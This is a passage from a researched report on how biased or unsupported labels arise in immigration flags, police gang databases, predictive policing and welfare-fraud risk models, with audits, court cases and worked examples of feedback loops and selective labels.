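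The two sides then settled. The district court's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval* (2026), filed on July 2, gives USCIS seven months, until about early February 2027, to rescind CARRP. In return, the green-card applicants dropped all their claims, which the court had put on hold and never decided. Both sides also gave up their right to appeal the earlier rulings, according to the court's *Order Granting Amended Joint Motion to Direct Notice of Settlement Agreement* (2026).

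King's ruling does not stop USCIS from using watchlist flags in whatever replaces CARRP, and ending CARRP does not by itself erase the labels it produced. Unless USCIS deletes or annotates them, someone could still find "Confirmed" in an old file and take it literally.

### Travel privileges and immigration observers

A July 2026 lawsuit alleges that the Department of Homeland Security carried suspicions from immigration enforcement into travel decisions. The plaintiffs, who had observed or protested against immigration agents, claim that the department used technology to identify them and then retaliated (Fischler, 2026, *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents*). Some say they lost TSA PreCheck or Global Entry, which give travellers who have passed a background check faster treatment at airport security and the border.

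One plaintiff, April Walker of San Diego, was watching agents in a Target parking lot in April. She says they boxed in her car, pointed a camera at her face and license plate, and let her leave only after she called 911. She had not shown them her driver's license, according to The Spokesman-Review's *DHS surveilled peaceful protesters and then yanked their Global Entry, federal lawsuit* (2026). Five days later she learned about the change to her Global Entry.

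The timing is suggestive but does not prove the allegation, since the government also revokes memberships for unrelated reasons. The department's records should settle the matter if they show who revoked each membership, when, and on what information. If the only new entry in Walker's file came from the parking lot encounter, her claim would be much stronger. If an official had begun the revocation in March, the encounter could not have caused it.

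## Police gang lists and predictive policing

Many police forces keep lists of suspected gang members, largely compiled from what officers see and write down on the street. Audits in California, Chicago and London found serious problems with such lists, including entries with no supporting evidence, but did not establish how many of the people listed were in gangs. Police records also depend on where officers go. A program that uses old records to direct officers can turn a small difference between two neighbourhoods into a large one.

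### Two criteria out of ten

California police forces share a gang database called CalGang, which held more than 150,000 people in November 2015. To add someone as a gang member, an officer had to find that the person met two of ten criteria, unless the person had admitted membership during a jail interview about housing, which was enough by itself.

*The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (California State Auditor, 2016) examined the records of 100 people on the list, 25 from each of four agencies. It checked the 563 criteria recorded for these people against arrest reports, field notes and other documents. The agencies lacked adequate support for 131 of the criteria (23%) and for listing 13 of the 100 people.

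| Criterion | Share of first entries that used it | Unsupported in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted being a member | 58% | 31 of 136 |
| Seen with documented gang members | 44% | 28 of 98 |
| Gang tattoos | 43% | 16 of 104 |
| Often in gang areas | 30% | 6 of 63 |
| Gang dress | 25% | 7 of 33 |
| Admitted membership in a jail interview | 24% | 3 of 35 |
| Arrested for an offence typical of gangs | 11% | 29 of 70 |
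| Gang symbols or hand signs | 7% | 3 of 12 |
| Named by a reliable informant | 6% | 8 of 11 |
| Named by an untested informant | 1% | 0 of 1 |

Even an admission, seemingly the best evidence on this list, can be recorded wrongly by the officer or clerk who enters it. In Sonoma County, the sheriff's office listed a man partly because he had supposedly admitted membership in a jail interview. The interview record showed that he had denied being a current member and had asked not to be housed with that gang.

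Some of the reasoning was circular. When the auditors asked why possessing ammunition counted as a gang offence, Sonoma's administrator answered that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime," which assumes the gang membership that the arrest was supposed to help prove. In Los Angeles, an entry cited a reliable informant, but the file mentioned none. The administrator there said the reliable source "would be the officer making the determination."

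The 13% and 23% apply only to the entries tested, and the auditors did not present them as estimates for the whole database. The figures measure how often entries lacked support, not how often labels were false. The auditors accepted an officer's written statement that a tattoo or style of dress was gang-related. A teenager who never joined a gang could still meet two criteria, both fully documented, by living on a street where the gang gathers and having a cousin who belongs to it.

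The gangs were poorly documented too. Three of the agencies had added gangs to the database, but they could show that a gang had met the definition when they entered it in only one of the nine cases tested. For the Sonoma region, which covered 30 other counties, one sergeant added the gangs and destroyed the summaries that other agencies had sent him. He also entered about 95% of his own agency's records and was responsible for auditing the region's records.

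Probably no one had checked the database closely. It contained 42 people who were apparently under a year old when police added them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members." Another 257 people had deletion dates more than 100 years away, including one with a criterion dated to the year 9992.

A 2014 law required police to notify most juveniles and their parents before adding the juveniles to a gang list, so that the families could object. Police in Los Angeles and Santa Ana failed to give proper notice for more than 70% of the 129 juvenile records that the auditors reviewed. The notices they did send gave families too little information to contest the label.

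A 2017 law then put California's Department of Justice in charge of CalGang, and regulations followed in 2020. That July, the state attorney general cut off access to the records that Los Angeles police had entered, after prosecutors charged officers there with falsifying field interview cards. By September 30, 2025, CalGang was down to 9,948 records, according to the California Department of Justice, and some people have more than one.

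Most of the latest decline came from automatic deletion. In the year to September 2025, the system deleted 5,650 expired records, while police added 1,982. Challenges from people who thought their label was wrong had much less effect. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General’s Annual Report on CalGang for 2024* lists 25 requests for removal in the previous year, of which police granted four. Audits can remove more people at once, because when a gang fails to meet the definition, its members must be removed too. In the 2025 report, 117 gangs failed.

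### Chicago and London

According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Chicago Police Department’s “Gang Database”* (2019), the department kept gang information in many databases, forms and mapping tools, so there was no single list to audit. The largest set the Inspector General analysed came from cards that officers filled in during arrests. Over about 20 years, officers used these cards to label 134,242 people as gang members, 95% of them Black or Latino.

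The Daily Line's *95% of Chicagoans listed as gang members by CPD are Black, Latino* (2019) reports that 88% of the gang designations relied on the person's own admission. On 11.7% of the cards, officers gave no reason for the label, and on 11.3% they named no gang. California's audit found a 23% failure rate for admissions, which is a reason not to take them at face value, though that rate can't be applied to another city.

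The department did not tell people they had been labeled, offered no appeal, and did not regularly remove old entries. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections* notes that more than 500 outside agencies had access. Immigration agencies made over 32,000 queries, but the log also included searches for other kinds of police data, so the number of gang checks is unclear.

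Chicago's police agreed to most of the recommendations and promised a new system. Two years later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's "Gang Database"* (2021) found "minimal progress", and the police were still using the old sources. Officers had said in interviews that gang information often became inaccurate as soon as they recorded it, and the department could not explain how the new system would stay more current. A later draft of the rules would have let district officers add people to the system without arresting them, but for eight months the public could see only the older, narrower draft.

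In September 2023 a civilian oversight commission voted 5–0 to require its approval for new police policies on gang data. Its president, Anthony Driver, said that his father had been on the list but had never been involved with gangs, according to the Community Commission for Public Safety and Accountability's *Meeting Minutes* (2023).

The Metropolitan Police scored each person on London's list, the Gangs Matrix, based on violence and weapons offences and on intelligence, then graded them red, amber or green. Officers needed reliable intelligence from more than one source that a person belonged to a gang before adding them. The list held 3,806 people in October 2017, 78% of them Black, according to Amnesty International UK's *Gangs Matrix*.

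The Matrix was also meant to identify people at risk of becoming victims. In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, found that police did not properly distinguish victims from offenders and shared the list more widely than necessary. Its *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* explains that the list had a valid purpose but police were using it unlawfully. A classifier trained to predict who was on the list could have learned to treat being stabbed as a sign of gang membership.

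Some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed from the Matrix, Local Government Lawyer reports. The Matrix shrank by 31%, to 2,676 people, in the year after a review by the Mayor of London. Police removed more than 1,100 others in 2022, when they were about to face a court challenge (Computer Weekly, *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*). They stopped using the Matrix on February 13, 2024.

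The Metropolitan Police maintained that the Matrix saved lives. They pointed to 7,000 people whose rate of convictions, cautions and warnings rose before police listed them, fell sharply afterwards and kept falling after police removed them. But police tend to list people when their offending is at its worst, and many would have calmed down, grown up or gone to prison anyway. A fair test would compare them with similar people whom police had not listed.

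It may no longer be possible to test the labels, because the police planned to destroy the data in February 2025. Destroying it protects the people listed but also removes the evidence of how many should never have been there. The Matrix's replacement scores people mainly on their offences, its entries expire sooner, and it is not shared with other agencies. In May 2024, 67% of the people on it were Black. Ffrench and Whitfield call the replacement racially discriminatory and write that the police have been unable to explain the figure. Katrina Ffrench founded one of the groups that sued over the Matrix. The percentage alone does not show how many labels are wrong, but it is a good reason to check the offence records behind the scores.

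### Gang points in immigration cases

Boston's police identified gang members by adding up points rather than counting criteria. *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland* (2022), a decision by the full First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, concerned a young Salvadoran asylum seeker who said that the gang MS-13 had threatened him because of his evangelical faith. An immigration judge did not believe him, largely because Boston's database listed him as a verified MS-13 member.

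Ten points were enough to label someone a gang member, and Diaz Ortiz had 21. He got most of them two at a time, when officers saw him with other young men they considered members or associates. The judges thought these reports showed a teenager spending time with friends and classmates. The record contained no explanation of why a contact was worth two points or why ten points established membership. The court sent his case back without deciding whether he belonged to the gang.

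Awarding points for contacts also lets one mistake spread. If police wrongly list a boy, his friend can become a verified member after officers see the two together five times. The friend's other friends then start collecting points when officers see them with him.

The federal government used a similar system in 2025, after President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against Venezuelans accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. The *Alien Enemy Validation Guide*, a scoring form made public in a lawsuit, let officers label someone a member at eight points. A tattoo they thought showed loyalty to the gang was worth four points, as was clothing or an insignia. If all the points came from symbols or associations, officers had to consult a supervisor and government lawyers, who could still approve the label.

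Ronna Rísquez, a Venezuelan journalist who wrote a book about the gang, has said its members do not use tattoos to show membership. If she is right, officers could photograph every tattoo accurately and still label the wrong people. The government said it did not rely on tattoos alone.

On March 15, 2025, the government flew 137 men to a prison in El Salvador under the Act before they could contest the label. In April, the Supreme Court held that people facing removal under the Act must first get notice and a chance to go to court. It ruled in May that roughly 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to object, was not enough. In December, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the government had denied the 137 men due process.

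A panel of the Fifth Circuit had also ruled in September that the president could not use the Act against the gang, but the full court set that decision aside to rehear the case. In these rulings, the courts considered notice and presidential power and did not test whether eight points identify a gang member.

### How a small difference grows

Gang lists can create a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs shape the labels later used to train or evaluate it. CalGang deletes an adult's record after five years unless further police contact shows that the person still meets the criteria. If officers stop a man more often because he is on the list, they have more chances to note his clothes and companions, and each note can restart the five years.

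Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for such a loop in predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) compared the drug offences that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived, based partly on a national survey. By this estimate, drug users lived all over the city, but the recorded offences clustered in a few poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods.

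Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. They also assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and when they added those incidents to the data, the program's forecasts for the same places kept rising.

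This was a simulation, and PredPol's makers said they did not use drug offences in their forecasts. Drug use is also an imperfect measure to compare with police records that include dealing. Still, the simulation shows how the program could predict more crime in an area because police had been more active there.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of drug crime, and a patrol finds five offences a week in either one. North happens to start with 11 records and South with 10. Each week, the program sends the only patrol to the district with more records.

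| Week | North's records | South's records | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 2 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 4 | 31 | 10 | 76% |
| 10 | 61 | 10 | 86% |

The patrol never goes to South, so it records no more offences there. If the office grades the program on new records, the program's forecasts will look perfect, because every newly recorded offence is in North, as predicted.

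Splitting patrols in proportion to past records is less extreme. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues, models this with an urn that holds one ball for each past record, in one colour for North and another for South. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

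When the two districts have equal crime rates, the urn does not favour either one on average, but early luck can have lasting effects. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour, North's final share will be between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases. A long record therefore reduces the effect of luck, but it does not correct a bias already in the record.

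When the rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets almost all the patrols, though this can take a long time. Suppose each patrol finds 1.1 offences in North and 1.0 in South. A fair split would give North 52% of patrols. If each district starts with 100 records and there are 100 patrols a week, North's share would be only a little over 60% after ten years.

But if the program uses only the previous week's records, the ratio between the districts grows by 10% every week. Starting from an even split, North gets 72% of patrols after ten weeks and 99% after a year. The danger of the loop depends heavily on how the program turns records into patrols.

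### Correcting for patrols

Let *p* be the share of patrols that go to North, and let λ_N and λ_S be the average number of offences that a patrol finds in each district. The expected numbers of new records are then in the ratio

North : South = p × λ_N : (1 − p) × λ_S

The patrol shares are what distort the comparison. Ensign and her co-authors therefore propose counting a discovered incident less when police were more likely to be there. In the two-district urn, the police add a ball for a North incident only with probability 1 − p, and for a South incident only with probability p. The expected additions become

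North : South = p(1 − p) × λ_N : (1 − p)p × λ_S = λ_N : λ_S

Suppose 80 patrols go to North and 20 to South, and each finds one offence. The raw records make North look four times as bad. If each North incident counts as 0.2 and each South incident as 0.8, both districts get 16, which is correct.

The correction cannot help if no patrols go to South, because there are no South incidents to count. It is unreliable if very few patrols go there. With 99 patrols in North and one in South, a single South incident counts as much as 99 in North, so the estimate depends heavily on what that one patrol happens to find.

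The police also need to know where officers really were. If the roster shows that they divided their time equally but they spent 80% of it in North, the program won't correct the biased records. Even accurate hours may not be enough. Officers who search twice as many people per hour in North will find more drugs there, and the formula will attribute the difference to a higher crime rate. If extra patrols scare dealers away or keep finding the same ones, the formula will instead underestimate crime in North.

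The correction also does not make a false record true. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful or biased policing. In nine of them, the software appears to have had access to records from the period of misconduct. The paper does not measure how much those records changed the forecasts. But if an officer plants drugs on someone, the arrest report may look just like an accurate one, and the program will give it the same weight as any other from that district.

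### Reports from residents

Crimes that residents report can stabilise the program because they are partly independent of patrols. A burglary victim may call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby. Suppose the version that uses only last week's records also receives residents' reports of 55 offences a week in North and 50 in South, in line with the true rates. North's share of patrols then settles at about 55% instead of rising towards 99%. Ensign and her co-authors likewise found that reported incidents weaken the loop without removing it.

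But the reports have to be representative. If North's residents trust the police less and report only half as many offences as before, North's share of patrols settles at about 39%, even though it has slightly more crime. *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines this problem in a simulation based on Bogotá. Differences in reporting led to misplaced forecasts even though the program learned only from victims' reports, not arrests.

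Field evidence is less alarming than the simulations, but narrower in scope. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) compares days when Los Angeles officers followed an algorithm's forecasts with days when they followed a human analyst's. It reports no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the days were assigned at random, so the comparison is fairly strong.

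The analysts also worked from police records, so existing practice could already have been skewed. The result suggests only that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than that practice. The trial lasted months, so it could have missed feedback loops that take years to become visible.

In 2013, Chicago police used a list of 426 people whom a program had rated as most at risk of involvement in gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, found that listed people were no more or less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The program may have been good at identifying shooters, but police may also have consulted the list when looking for suspects, in which case the arrests do not independently confirm the scores.

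### Finding a loop in the records

To tell these explanations apart, an auditor needs to know when each record was made, who started the encounter, and whether the system's output prompted it. The hours that officers spent in each district are also essential. Here is what a loop might look like in hypothetical data from the month before a program began and a month a year later:

| | North before | North after | South before | South after |
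|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences reported by residents | 100 | 102 | 98 | 99 |
| Offences found by officers | 50 | 120 | 50 | 20 |
| Patrol hours | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 200 |
| Offences found per 100 patrol hours | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Officers now find six times as many offences in North as in South. But residents report about as many as before, and officers find the same number per hour of patrol in both places. The obvious explanation is that patrols shifted to North without any change in where crime happens. A program trained only on the total number of offences officers found would have missed this.

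A record can be a product of the program only if it was created after the program launched, so auditors need to know when each record was created. They can then train one version of the program on records from before the launch and another on all records, and compare their forecasts for the places that got extra patrols. Wrong dates, such as the year 9992 in some CalGang entries, would make this comparison difficult. The database should also show when each record was entered or changed, because an officer may add an old observation only after the program has flagged the person.

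A resident's call that has nothing to do with the gang list can still lead to new gang records that depend on it. For example, an officer responding to a noise complaint may see a listed gang member in the kitchen and write down everyone else's name. A database that stores only "resident call" for the whole event would not show that the list led to the new records.

Each label should therefore have its own record of what prompted it, including whether the officer had seen a forecast, a score or an earlier gang entry. If officers made the last five of a man's six entries after checking the list, an auditor should not treat the six as independent sightings. Police could also send a small share of patrols to places chosen at random. Those patrols would find some offences in places where the program never sends officers, and the auditor would know each place's exact chance of getting a random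 patrol.

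## Welfare-fraud models trained on past investigations

Welfare offices sometimes check a few benefit recipients at random. The results show how far a risk model's training data differ from the population it will screen. In Rotterdam, about half of the model's training cases were labeled "unlawful", but random checks found irregularities in only about a fifth of recipients. The label also did not separate honest mistakes from fraud, and Sweden's social insurance agency had the same problem. Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the Swedish agency have since stopped using their models.

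### How Rotterdam labelled its cases

In August 2016, Rotterdam and the consultancy Accenture started work on a model to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they were receiving too much money. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report by the city's project team, explains that the team did not try to predict fraud because the available data could not always prove intent. The team instead counted a past case as positive, labelling it "unlawful", if, after an investigation, the city had reclaimed money or had ended or adjusted the benefit.

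This label covers both people who hid a second income and people who forgot to report a new flatmate. It may even cover people whom the city had underpaid, because the rule counted any adjustment to the benefit, whether up or down. If the city had investigated someone several times, the team used the first investigation that found something, so one finding was enough for the label, however many other investigations found nothing.

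The team's first dataset described people as they appeared in the files well after the investigations. A model trained on it learned that recipients living in "Suriname" or "Breda" were unusually likely to be receiving benefits unlawfully. Investigators had probably discovered where these people really lived and corrected their addresses, which had been listed as "Rotterdam". The team therefore had to reconstruct what the city had known about each person just before the investigation began.

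Almost all past investigations started with a signal, such as a tip from a resident or a report of income. The city also investigated whole categories of people, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, and some people at random. The version of the model the city used in 2020 and 2021 was trained on 12,707 past investigations, according to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center. It used 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

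### A blind test

In 2017 the team tested an early version on two random samples, one drawn from the thousand people with the highest scores and the other from all recipients. It mixed the two samples and passed the cases to investigators who did not know which sample each person came from.

| Result of the investigation | 151 people with high scores | 101 people picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| City ended the benefit or reclaimed money | 40.4% | 30.7% |
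| City ended the benefit | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| City reclaimed money | 23.8% | 24.8% |

The project team concluded that the model worked. The gap in the last row is negligible, and the gap in the first could easily be chance (p = 0.13). But the model found more people whose benefits the city then ended, and that difference is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01).

The model may also have been accidentally predicting who was about to start work or study, as the project team itself suspected. Some people on the original lists had left welfare before anyone could investigate them, and 8% of the high scorers had apparently gone into work or study, compared with 3% of the random group. All the high scorers had also been investigated before, compared with 31% of the random group, so the model may partly have learned whom the city tends to investigate.

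### What reporters found inside the model

In March 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) and WIRED published results from running the model themselves. Rotterdam had given them the code and the trained model, and had accidentally included training data in a file of charts. To test the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores.

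Rotterdam's model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. An invented "migrant mother" was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Because Rotterdam withheld the labels, Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the city had also found more overpayments in the groups with higher scores.

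Age affected the score more than anything else, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. The model therefore had very little evidence for the high scores it gave to young people. (The Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an official description of the system, lists age among the things the model did not process, which conflicts with the reporters' analysis.)

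Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at its performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh given the blind test, though that test used an earlier version of the model. If random checks find irregularities in 21% of people, a method that is 50% better finds them in about 32%, so about two thirds of investigations find none.

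The people flagged had little chance to object. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* (2021), a report by the city's court of audit, found that recipients could not properly see the algorithm's role in their invitation to an interview. The city replied that the model estimated risk and did not detect fraud, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2021), written answers to the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

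Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 and has not used it since early 2022. The city then tried to build a better one but gave up because it could not rule out that variables such as language skills would stand in for people's origins.

### Fraud that nobody looked for

During the 2017–18 session, a member of the Dutch House of Representatives pointed out to a minister that fraud could be just as common in the neighbourhoods that officials do not check.

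A welfare office's files cannot rule this out, because they contain only selective labels. Let Y = 1 if a person is committing fraud, let D = 1 if somebody investigates that person, and let x stand for what the office knows beforehand. The office wants to know the chance of fraud given x, which is

P(Y=1 | x) = P(Y=1 | D=1, x) × P(D=1 | x) + P(Y=1 | D=0, x) × P(D=0 | x)

A welfare agency's files supply everything needed to estimate the fraud rate among people with characteristics x except P(Y=1 | D=0, x), the rate among those whom nobody investigated. The agency has to assume a value for that rate, and a convenient choice is zero.

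Suppose 5% of people in each of two groups, A and B, commit fraud. The office investigates a random 40% of group A and a random 10% of group B, and detects every case of fraud among them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People committing fraud | 500 | 500 |
| People investigated | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds found | 200 | 50 |
| Fraud rate if everyone else counts as honest | 2% | 0.5% |
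| Fraud rate among people investigated | 5% | 5% |

A model that learns from the fifth row will rate group A as four times as risky as group B, although the groups are identical. The last row, which leaves out everyone the office did not investigate, gives the right answer, but that alone may not justify leaving them out.

Comparing fraud rates among the people investigated works only if investigators choose people at random within each group. Suppose they act on weak hints in group A but wait for a solid tip in group B, and find 250 frauds in each. The fraud rate among the people investigated is 6.25% in group A and 25% in group B, so fraud looks four times as common in group B. This time, counting everyone else as honest gives 2.5% for both groups, which is too low but at least equal.

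Rotterdam left the people it had not investigated out of its training data, so it did not label them as non-fraudulent by default. But its model could still pick up biases from how people were selected for investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives the example that if tips uncover more fraud than other methods, and more of the tips are about women, the model will associate being a woman with fraud.

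The records alone are not enough to determine which assumption is right. In the table, the 6,000 uninvestigated people in group A could all be honest or all be committing fraud, so the group's true fraud rate could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. For group B, the range is 0.5% to 90.5%.

### Random checks and strict caseworkers

The best remedy is to investigate some people at random. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, did this in 2017 for a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. It investigated 5,082 people chosen by a machine-learning model and 1,047 chosen at random. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results from the agency's inspectorate and analysed them with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

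Among the people the model had flagged, its precision was nearly equal for the two sexes, at 1.08 times as high for men as for women. The random sample showed a larger disparity, which an auditor could not have found from the flagged cases alone. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to flag them. Among people who had made no mistakes, it was 1.7 times as likely to flag women as men.

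Random checks are expensive and burden the people checked. If 5% of people commit fraud, an office that investigates 1,000 at random will ask about 950 honest people for bank statements and perhaps visit their homes. It will find around 50 frauds and can estimate the overall fraud rate with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but the sample is too small to train a model with 315 variables.

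Random selection also doesn't change how investigators decide what to record. Rotterdam reclaimed money from 13% of people in an earlier random sample of 771, but from nearly 25% of the random group in the 2017 test. Gemeente Rotterdam suggests that more recipients may have been sharing living costs or that investigators may have been making different choices.

An office can also learn something from old files if some of its caseworkers refer more people for investigation than others. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and their colleagues developed this idea for bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court finds out whether defendants would skip trial only if a judge releases them, so lenient judges produce the most labels. The researchers take the people whom lenient judges released and count as jailed those an algorithm rates riskiest, until the release rate matches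 a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the rest fail to appear with how many of the stricter judge's releases do.

In a welfare office, the caseworkers who refer the most people for investigation produce the most labels. Suppose two caseworkers are each randomly assigned 1,000 applications. Anna refers 400, and investigators find 45 frauds. Ben refers 100, and they find 20. If a model ranks Anna's 400 referrals and the top 100 contain 28 of the frauds, then Anna and the model together would have found 8 more frauds than Ben with the same number of investigations. This comparison can be made without investigating anyone new.

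The comparison fails if the office gives Anna the difficult cases, because she may then have more fraud to find, or if investigators apply a looser definition of fraud to her referrals. It also gives no information about the 600 applications she did not refer, so it will not detect fraud that every caseworker misses.

### When a suspicion becomes a fraud

In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, officials treated suspicions as findings. The government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Some fell into poverty, and the cabinet resigned in 2021.

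The tax authority, which pays the benefit, used a risk model to choose some of the parents it investigated. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In April 2022 the regulator fined it another €3.7 million over a separate list of some 270,000 possible fraudsters. The tax authority had no legal basis for this list, which contained wrong and outdated information.

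It is still unclear how much of the harm came from the model. The parliamentary inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024) put much of the blame on bad choices in how the government designed, introduced and carried out its laws. With better labels, the office could have recorded small errors as small, but parents would still have faced a rule that punished those errors severely.

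Sweden's Social Insurance Agency estimated that it wrongly paid out 1.3 billion kronor a year in the sick-child benefit, including 800 million to deliberate cheats. To estimate the fraud, its caseworkers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although the caseworkers had not investigated intent.

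Under the agency's two-day cut-off, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraudulent. With a four-day cut-off, just over 6% would have. The agency refused to explain why it chose two days, saying this would help people who want to cheat.

Few of the agency's suspicions ended in a conviction:

| Sick-child benefit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Suspected fraud investigated by the agency in 2022 | 5,520 |
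| Referred to the police | 1,686 |
| Outcomes that prosecutors reported in 2023 | 1,054 |
| Convictions | 166 |
| Plea bargains | 83 |

Only 24% of the 5,520 outcomes in 2023 were convictions or plea bargains. Some people in the other cases may also have been guilty, since intent is hard to prove and prosecutors drop weak cases. But a dataset that labels all 5,520 cases "fraud" includes many in which fraud was never established.

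The agency could instead use separate labels for payment errors, suspected intent to defraud, proven intent, and people it has not investigated. A model could then predict errors, and the agency could respond with a phone call instead of a fraud investigation. Rotterdam's team considered predicting different types of irregularity separately but kept a broad, simple label because separate predictions needed more data and more complex models.

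Separate labels leave fewer examples in each category, and 249 convictions and plea bargains is a small training set. Police and prosecutors also choose which cases to pursue, so a model trained only on convictions might learn which parents are easy to prosecute.

Even the simplest label, a payment error, depends on who decides. Sweden's inspectorate recently recommended that Försäkringskassan make clear who is responsible for judging whether a payment was wrong. In its reply, the agency promised staff clearer guidance on the burden and standard of proof for several benefits, and said that specialists would temporarily check cases before they go to the staff who reclaim money (Försäkringskassan, 2025).

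The agency stopped using its model for the sick-child benefit in the summer of 2025, soon after the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, began an inquiry. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences. These data are a better source of labels because they can show whether a parent was at work on a day they claimed to be at home.

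### The case for risk models

Agencies have a reasonable argument for these models. They cannot investigate everyone, so they have to choose whom to check. Each investigation of an honest person takes time and causes worry. Rotterdam adds that overpayments are easier to repay if the city finds them early. The Swedish agency argues that its models are more accurate than random selection and that a human investigator always makes the final decision.

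Rotterdam's figures give this argument some support. Before the model, the city often picked people by how they lived, such as men living alone. Investigating people who fit these profiles led the city to end a benefit or reclaim money in 25% to 27% of cases, barely more than the 24% in the earlier random sample. The model's rate of 40%, against 31%, is a larger improvement. If those rates held, the city could find 1,000 irregularities with about 2,500 investigations instead of 3,300. But with groups this small, the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 22 percentage points.

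The argument about the human investigator is weaker because being investigated is itself a burden. Reporters describe Dutch investigators going through laundry and counting toothbrushes, and payments can stop while a case is open.

Some critics object to profiling regardless of its accuracy. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) offers lawyers and judges arguments for challenging governments' use of profiling. *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie, 2026), by a Dutch state commission, also expresses great concern about profiling, but supports analysing data about people, with their consent, to uncover inequality.

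### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to answer many of these objections in advance. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and was supposed to send fewer people to investigators while finding more serious errors. It used 15 variables and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and advocates, which opposed the project.

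The labels were still a problem. Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

In a first test on recent applications, which did not affect the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city therefore reweighted the training data, giving Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among investigation-worthy cases, and doing the reverse among the others. This nearly closed the gap, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

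Reweighting changes how much the model learns from each label, but it does not check whether the label is right. In a live pilot in summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

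Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because the city set the threshold too low. That is an easy mistake to make when half of the training cases are positive but few real applicants are. The city could have fixed it by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

Amsterdam ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

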